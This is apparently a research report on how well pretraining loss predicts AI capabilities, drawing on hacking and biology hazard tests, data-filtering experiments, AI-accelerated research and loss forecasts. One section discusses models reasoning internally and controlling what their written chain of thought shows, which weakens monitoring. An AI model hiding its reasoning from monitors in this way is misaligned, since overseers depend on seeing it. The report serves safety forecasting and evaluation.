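Reinforcement learning and extra computation at use strengthen each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 in 2024 show the model's accuracy on a school maths competition rising from roughly 20% to 80% with about a hundred times more computation at use, and from about a third to two thirds with a hundred times more reinforcement learning. A score for o1 therefore includes both effects, and a forecast has to make an assumption about each.

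Users can also have a model attempt the same task several times. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The model and its loss stay the same, but ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is in breaking into a computer.

Redwood Research lists further changes that can improve performance without lowering loss:

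- choosing a different mix of training text
- training the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one
- letting the model take in more text at once
- running the model more efficiently, so that the same money buys more reasoning
- improving the harness that connects it to tools.

Some of these changes happen during pretraining, so even with post-training held fixed, capability can depend on the training recipe as well as on loss. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given level of practical performance by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The corresponding estimate for a given loss was about 3. The gap between the two is a guess at how much algorithmic progress isn't reflected in a loss curve, and Redwood Research thought the gap could be substantially larger.

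### Which skills improved?

The gains from reinforcement learning have been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best fit on three of them: the public capability index, an index of maths benchmarks, and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). On these three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

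The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that accelerated give heavy weight to programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a program can check the answers. AECI resembles the public index, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 may overstate how much reinforcement learning improved skills that are harder to check, such as planning a laboratory experiment, and may understate how much it improved competitive programming.

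Epoch AI also cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated in its trends.

OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in 2026, suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations and arrived later at Anthropic. Many people instead attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help write code for AI development.

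OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4o and o3, so better pretraining probably doesn't explain its acceleration. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and its acceleration came between those dates, so better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both could be responsible.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Pachocki argues that AI methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that is already there. If so, reinforcement learning elicits abilities that the base model already has, and gains should run out once it has elicited all the useful ones. Loss would then be a fair guide to a model's potential, even if it didn't reflect the model's current performance. If reinforcement learning can instead build abilities that the base model lacked, a given loss does not limit what the model could learn to do.

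The training method gives some support to the elicitation view, because a model can only learn from successes it already has some of the time. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a hundred attempts will probably include a success or two to reinforce, but with a success rate of one in a billion, there will almost certainly be nothing to reward.

Reinforcement learning also gives a model very little information to learn from. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that during most of pretraining, each token of text provides about 3 bits of information. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. A maths problem with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than pretraining. For a task that takes a million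 tokens, the ratio is 3 million. So little information might be enough to select among skills a model already has, but it seems a slow way to teach a whole subject such as virology.

These figures are upper limits, and they don't account for how useful each bit is. Knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment. Developers may also find ways to give credit for partial success, which would provide more than one bit per attempt.

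The best argument against the elicitation view is the history of reinforcement learning. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at Go, and one version started from random play, so it had no skill for training to draw out. A commenter on the Redwood Research post doubted the elicitation view for this kind of reason, and also because OpenAI was investing so much compute in reinforcement learning. Also, once a model reliably solves easy problems, it may start to occasionally solve harder ones that used to be out of reach, and training can then reinforce those successes.

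Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities by letting base models attempt each problem many times. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. In the same year, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its starting model failed on every attempt. The answer probably depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, and developers have since greatly increased the amount.

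This dispute matters less for a safety forecast than it might seem. Suppose a base model completes some dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to once in two. Even if the ability was there all along, a user who couldn't recognise the one good attempt could not have used it before. Screening off fails whichever side is right, because the usable capability has changed and the pretraining loss has not. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

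The dispute matters more for unexpected abilities. When pretraining improved, models got better at thousands of things that nobody had aimed for, because their training text covered almost everything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hypothesizes that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow gains, and points out that DeepMind's Atari systems usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. If so, the abilities that improve while loss stays the same should mostly be ones that developers chose to train. Developers would then have a good idea of where to look for them, but outside forecasters who don't know the training tasks would not.

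### Equal loss before fine-tuning, unequal results after it

Several controlled studies have found that base models with the same loss don't benefit equally from the same post-training. A forecaster therefore can't correct for post-training by adding a fixed allowance to every model.

In 2021, Tay and colleagues at Google trained language models of many shapes and then fine-tuned them. Performance after fine-tuning depended on the balance between depth (the number of layers) and width, and pretraining loss did not reliably predict it.

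In 2023, Liu and colleagues at Stanford studied why models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text generated by known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Training a model further after it reached this minimum still improved its results on later tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same minimal loss. The better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to their parameters barely affected the loss. The artificial text and known minimum make this setup very different from commercial training, but the experiment shows that two models can predict equally well and still differ in what they have learned.

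More pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In 2025, Springer and colleagues compared copies of OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after the same kind of fine-tuning it scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers argue that long pretraining made the parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damaged more of what the model had learned. The effect was small, and the model was a small one trained on far more text than is usual for its size.

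Before relying on a loss forecast, developers could check for such differences by giving each new base model the same brief fine-tuning and scoring the result. This would cost far less than full post-training, but developers could not do it until the base model existed, and it would not show how the model responds to months of reinforcement learning.

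## Does loss predict dangerous capabilities in particular?

Loss predicts exam averages and capability indices better than it predicts most single skills, but these measures combine many skills, most of them harmless. People who forecast dangerous capability care about a few skills, such as finding security flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. These are harder to predict than most, partly because so little of the text on which developers measure loss involves them.

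### A large gain in skill can barely change the loss

Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the held-out text concerns a hazardous skill, and that a new model's loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The probability of the right token rises by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4, for example from 10% to 74%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by:

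2 / 100,000 = 0.00002

The difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 was tiny, but it was still 100 times as large. An error of 0.01 in forecasting the loss would be 500 times as large.

A bigger held-out set is not a practical way to detect the change. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. To measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.00001 nats, half the size of the change, a developer would need (0.5 / 0.00001)^2 tokens, which is 2.5 billion. Even then, any other difference between the models would hide the change. Text about the hazardous subject would require far fewer tokens. If the standard deviation on that text were 2 nats, 1,000 tokens would give a standard error of about 0.06 nats, small enough to make a fall of 2 nats obvious.

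Average loss could predict a dangerous skill without measuring it directly. A model that improves at chemistry, long calculations and following instructions will probably improve at a hazardous task that needs all three. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the skill comes from general ability, which loss tracks fairly well, and how much from specialised text, practice or tools.

Dilution also varies between fields. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and much of what helps a model understand code also helps it find flaws in it. If one token in 100 were relevant to security, the same fall of 2 nats on those tokens would lower the average loss by 0.02 nats, which a developer could easily detect. Loss should therefore be a better guide to a model's capability in cyberattack than in biology.

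Unlike trivia and school maths, hazardous skills are ones that developers try to remove, for instance by deleting dangerous text from the training data. If they succeed, the model gets worse at these skills while its average loss hardly changes, so better safeguards weaken the link between loss and dangerous capability.

### Cyberattack

Evaluators often test hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give results for four models whose losses also appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

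| Model | Pretraining loss | High-school challenges solved | University challenges solved | Professional challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

GPT-4.5's results suggest that a lower loss helps with the easier challenges. GPT-4.5 had no large-scale training in reasoning, yet it solved far more high-school challenges than GPT-4o and slightly more than o1. On the professional challenges, which are closest to real attacks, it did hardly better than GPT-4o, which solved 1%, while o3 solved 59% despite having a higher loss than GPT-4.5. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and the others had twelve, but two extra attempts can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

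The official risk ratings are much coarser than these scores. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. In the card for o3, it rates the model below its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, despite o3's much better hacking results.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that some upcoming models might reach "High" in cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, this meant they could eventually help with complex intrusions or develop zero-day exploits, which attack flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The company pointed to a rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for a coding model in November. Two months later, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model for cybersecurity.

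Loss would have been a poor basis for that warning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forecaster watching only the loss would have seen little reason for concern in late 2025, even though direct tests already showed rapid progress.

The case for loss is stronger from 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again. Pachocki observes that models became strong at both cyberattack and mathematics below a log-perplexity of 0.8. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can independently find and exploit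 unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761.

OpenAI chose the figure of 0.8 after seeing the results, so if strong hacking had appeared at 0.85, that would now be the threshold. Yudkowsky's objection matters here because a forecaster earns credit for a link function only by fixing it before seeing the results, and nobody had said which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki has said in advance that he expects further transformative capabilities near 0.70, but he names no particular ability, so almost any outcome could count as a success. It is still reasonable to respond by testing more widely before the next large fall in loss.

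More reasoning, which doesn't change pretraining loss, is another possible cause of the recent gains. In its announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that Sol and two other models, Terra and Luna, became much better at ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when they reasoned more. Models with a loss below 0.8 have presumably also had more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, so their hacking scores don't show how much of the gain comes from pretraining.

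### Biology

For biology, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that changed the training data and kept almost everything else the same. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed documents about dual-use biology, which is research that could be used for good or harm.

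The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter deleted any training document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents from being deleted, and removed only 4.96% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

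The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A model can get 46% of the original questions right by always picking the longest of the four answers, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions on which the model judges each possible answer without seeing the others.

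The filtered models did no better than chance on this second set. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

These were test scores, but they suggest that the average loss on ordinary text would barely differ either. Removing biology papers should have almost no effect on loss on a held-out set of code. A link function fitted to unfiltered models would then assign the filtered models far too much biological risk. Conversely, if a developer added a large specialist collection on virology, the model could gain hazardous knowledge with little change in its average loss, and the forecast would be too low.

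Evaluators can detect the difference using perplexity if they measure it on the right text. The test with separate answers compares the model's perplexity on each answer, adjusted for length. A developer could similarly record loss on a small set of specialist documents alongside its usual average. The developer would have to restrict access to that set, and the loss on it would reflect what the model knows more than what it can do.

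Capability also depends on more than the knowledge stored in the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering, and the filtered models did well. A search tool might therefore restore some of the capability that filtering removed, though the researchers note that a person could use the same tool without the model.

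Filtering was much harder to undo by further training than circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Circuit breaking initially did about as well on the tests, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. So two models with similar hazard scores can carry very different risks once someone modifies them, and pretraining loss would not reveal which one is riskier.

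The models were small, and factual questions don't test the practical laboratory skill and planning that a real attack would need. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from neighbouring fields. But biological risk ratings for commercial models have also changed while loss stayed the same. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk low and o1's medium, though the two have the same loss. In July 2025, during the long period when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, the company began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

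### AI research

METR tests AI models on skills that could speed up the development of AI. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the earlier ones.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at coding, where a program can check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because a model has only one average loss, the same number corresponds to both its excellent programming and its poor research judgment.

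This matters because the slowest part of research can limit the whole process. If models do half of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. If models do 80%, it goes five times as fast, and faster models could not raise that figure without taking over some of the remaining 20%. Forecasters of automated research therefore need to know how good models are at their weakest relevant skills, and average loss is a poor guide to that.

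AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

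Loss may fail as an early sign of AI research ability, because a model with that ability can help its developer find better data, architectures and optimisers, which lower the next model's loss. Low loss would then be partly a result of automated research, and would appear only after the dangerous capability was already in use. A correlation between loss and research skill doesn't show whether the skill or the better pretraining came first.

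### Reasoning without writing it down

The best evidence for loss as a predictor concerns a model's ability to do difficult reasoning internally, without writing it out. This ability makes AI systems harder to oversee, though it isn't harmful in itself. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and a model that can reason internally may write down less of what a monitor needs to see.

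In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower base-model perplexity are better at reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and found that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with this ability in models fine-tuned from it. This matters because the correlation survives post-training, which weakens many other links between loss and capability.

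There is good reason to expect this link, because a model in pretraining has to predict each token without first making notes. If the text says "17 × 24 =", the model can assign a high probability to 408 only by remembering the answer or doing the multiplication internally. Pretraining loss therefore measures something very close to reasoning without written steps. It is much less directly related to performance on a long hacking task that involves tools and repeated attempts.

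Even for unwritten reasoning, loss is not enough, because two models with the same loss but different architectures could differ in how much they can work out without writing. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. One possible change is to pass information through the same layers several times before each token, which gives the model more internal computation. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, known as a looped transformer.

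Oversight also depends on whether a model can control what its written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase this control. They describe both measures as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Loss can give some warning of unwritten reasoning, but to find out how well a model can control its written reasoning, a developer has to test it after post-training.

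### Earlier forecasts and what happened next

Forecasts made before the results came in are a better test than thresholds drawn afterwards. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting test scores. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the score directly or through an intermediate measure. The intermediate measure was either a chat rating, based on people's choices between two models' answers, or a general score, the weighted combination of benchmark results that accounts for the most variation between models.

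They hid the later results for 38 models and tried to predict them from the earlier ones. The errors below are for the leading models on six ordinary benchmarks. They are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Route to the predicted score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the chat rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
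| Through the general score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The compute figures are closely related to loss. Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. This ranks models by expected loss, but it assumes that one formula fits them all and so leaves out improvements in the training recipe. In a separate comparison across all the models, the general score predicted benchmarks with an error of 6.8 points, against 10.2 for this adjusted compute, so scores on other tests were a better guide than a loss inferred from size and data. However, there were few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

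Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and chat ratings to forecast how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. They made one forecast for models with simple tools and another for models with the best available set-up.

| Test | Forecast with simple tools | Forecast with the best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
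| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast that assumed the best setup was slightly too high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9%. But the same model scored about 74% with a minimal public harness, 20 points above the forecast that assumed simple tools. Newer models no longer needed much of the elaborate software that earlier ones did.

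The hacking forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues did not expect the best systems to reach 90% on Cybench until about December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. Anthropic reported close to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with thirty attempts per challenge. It had reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 with ten attempts, and the extra attempts account for some of the gap between the two scores. For RE-Bench, the forecast's interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, too wide to be much help in planning.

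They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of the models they used to fit them came from before reasoning training became common. A forecast based on OpenAI's loss would have had the same weakness, since the loss did not reflect the shift to reasoning training.

A more recent forecast also soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest METR time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted what the longest would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median guess to 24 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At the old rate, getting from five to 12 hours would have taken roughly eight months, but Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor.

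The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few long tasks. A forecast using Anthropic's loss may well have done better, since that loss was falling at the time. Outsiders couldn't try this because Anthropic did not publish the loss figures until December. Both companies could now try it themselves by fitting a link function to their older models and comparing its predictions with the hazard results of the later ones.

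### How many models have both measurements?

Cotra and Denain count 13 OpenAI models with published losses. Anthropic has published losses for at least seven of its released models. Most of the released models also have safety reports, so perhaps 15 to 20 models have both a published loss and some published hazard evaluation.

They do not form one dataset, because the two companies measure loss on different text and their hazard tests change as models become too capable for them. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 has four biology tests, and its cybersecurity section covers capture-the-flag challenges, a benchmark called CVE-Bench, a simulated network and outside evaluations. Earlier models did not all take the same tests. OpenAI also changed its rating scale in 2025, so o1's "Medium" rating has no exact equivalent on the scale used for o3.

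The four models in the capture-the-flag table are the closest thing to a matched sample. Among them, the correlation between loss and the share of high-school challenges solved is close to zero, at −0.09. For professional challenges it is 0.35, meaning that models with *higher* loss tended to do better. We can't infer much about the underlying relationship from either figure, because with four models a correlation has to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold falls to about 0.55 in either direction with 13 models and about 0.46 with 19.

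A small sample can refute a strong claim. If the training recipe made no difference to capability once loss was known, GPT-4o and o3 should have had similar hacking scores, and one large, reliable difference shows that they did not. Supporting a forecast takes much more data. Suppose 13 models had all passed a safety test and the next model came from the same population. The 95% upper limit on its chance of failing would still be 21%, because a population with that failure rate would produce 13 passes in a row about 5% of the time. Even that limit wouldn't apply to a new model with a lower loss than all the others, because it would not be from the same population.

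Researchers could build a better sample without waiting for the large companies. Ivanov has measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, and evaluators could give all 19 the same hacking and biology tests under the same conditions. The results would share one loss scale and one definition of each hazard, though they would still leave out the most capable closed models.

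Comparing even 19 models from different developers would leave many differences in training uncontrolled. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which allow a better-controlled comparison. Anyone can measure both groups' loss on general text, code and specialist biology, and see which of these losses, if any, tracks the hazardous knowledge that the filter removed.

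## Can the loss itself be forecast by date?

A forecast such as "a model will be able to carry out a skilled cyberattack on its own by mid-2028" requires a prediction of the loss developers will have reached by then and a link function that predicts capability from loss. Even a perfect link function gives the wrong date if the predicted loss is wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell to a level that its earlier trend would have reached years later.

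### A planned run and a calendar year

A scaling law predicts the loss that a particular recipe will reach with a given amount of compute and data. OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's loss accurately. The company had chosen the recipe and the budget, so the fitted constants were the only unknowns in the formula.

Someone forecasting the loss of the best model in 2028 has no planned run to start from, so they have to guess how much compute a leading developer will use for one run, whether the developer will have enough good text, and how much better its algorithms will be. Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If a developer uses four times as much compute as it did at the starting date, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss to a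 third, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

The invented scaling law from the start of the report had a floor of 0.6 and a current loss of 1.0, and a hundredfold increase in compute halved the part of the loss above the floor. Three guesses about growth lead to these forecasts:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Loss after three years |
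|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 64 times | 0.81 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 1,728 times | 0.73 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 15,625 times | 0.69 |

The forecasts differ by 0.12 even though they all use the same law and assume its constants are exactly right. For a planned run, an error of 0.01 might be realistic.

If effective compute grows steadily, the law also implies that the loss falls by less each year. In the middle row, it falls by 0.12 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third. A forecaster who extends a straight line through past losses assumes that effective compute will grow faster every year.

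### OpenAI's loss since 2022

The figures Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 show how uneven progress can be. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心 gives those for the two newest models.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
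| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about the same as GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then changed little until the end of 2025, except in GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Most of the fall came later, when the loss dropped by about 0.115 in the seven months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

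Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain published an analysis for METR with their colleague Tom Cunningham. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A two-line fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from about a dozen models, only a few of which came out after February 2026. The slope of 0.022 doesn't describe any real period very well, because it averages the early drop to GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no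 change.

Anyone forecasting loss by date also has to specify whether the date is when a model exists or when the public can use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it in March 2023. When the loss falls by 0.022 a year, a seven-month delay hardly matters, but at 0.156 a year it shifts the loss on a given date by 0.09. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model equals about ten weeks of decline at the recent rate.

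### What the old trend would have predicted

If a forecaster in January 2026 had known the slope of 0.022 a year and extended it to November, the forecast would have depended on where the line started.

| Starting point | Predicted loss, November 2026 | Error for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| METR's first line | about 0.86 | about 0.10 |

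The last row is the fairest test because METR's line uses all the models released before the break. Its value comes from the difference between the two slopes. If loss falls by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, it ends up 0.10 lower after nine months. This assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra lies on METR's second line.

An error of 0.10 equals about four and a half years of progress at OpenAI's old rate, so the forecaster would have expected a loss of 0.761 in mid-2031. Any capability linked to that loss would have arrived in 2026 instead, no matter how accurate the link function was.

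Testing the method on past data would probably not have given a warning. Epoch AI's study of capability trends used a sensible procedure, which was to fit each candidate curve to the early data, measure how well it predicted the next six months, add one observation and repeat. The study also checked whether leaving out a single model changed which curve did best. But a forecaster who applied this procedure to OpenAI's loss at the end of 2025 would have found mostly small errors since GPT-4, and might have reported a narrow margin of error just before the largest miss in the series.

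The same uncertainty now affects forecasts of the next few years. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70. The table shows how many months after November 2026 OpenAI would reach 0.70 if its loss fell linearly. The second and fourth rows apply METR's range of four to ten to the old slope.

| Fall in loss per year | Months from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss | Months from the internal model's loss |
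|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 33 | 17 |
| 0.088 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.156 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.220 | 3 | 2 |

OpenAI will have an internal model in that range in early 2027 if the recent rate continues, or in 2028 if the old rate returns. To choose between these dates, we need to explain why the loss started to fall faster.

### Could the break be a measurement error?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, given how little held-out data OpenAI used.

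A small sample is unlikely to explain a drop this large, because every model predicts the same text. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 100,000 tokens give the average difference a standard error of about 0.002 nats. The true error would be larger because neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, but the drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra was more than 50 times this estimate.

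The change of tokeniser came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss would be about 0.86 per GPT-4 token instead of 0.904. OpenAI would then have made clear progress in a period when it now seems to have made almost none.

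A change in training data is harder to rule out. The held-out text is all code from one company. If OpenAI's 2026 models trained on much more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this text would fall further than their loss on prose. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

### Catching up after failed attempts

Another explanation is that 2026 was less unusual than the years before it. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that was already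 available for a successful run. gw considers this the null hypothesis against which other explanations should be tested, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 provides some support for this. It reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI's later models went back to about 0.90, presumably because smaller base models were cheaper to run. The flat stretch therefore partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to build products on. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.066 a year, which is three times the old slope rather than seven times.

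Larger models are part of this explanation, and could also explain some of the fall without any backlog of research. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's biggest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more. A developer can suddenly increase the size of a run by giving it a bigger share of its existing chips, but can't keep doing this without buying more. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models or the compute they used, so outsiders can't separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms.

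### Faster research with AI

AI systems may also be helping researchers find better ways to train new models. If so, loss could keep falling at the faster rate, or fall faster still. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

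Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of capability progress:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
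2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, close to her estimate.

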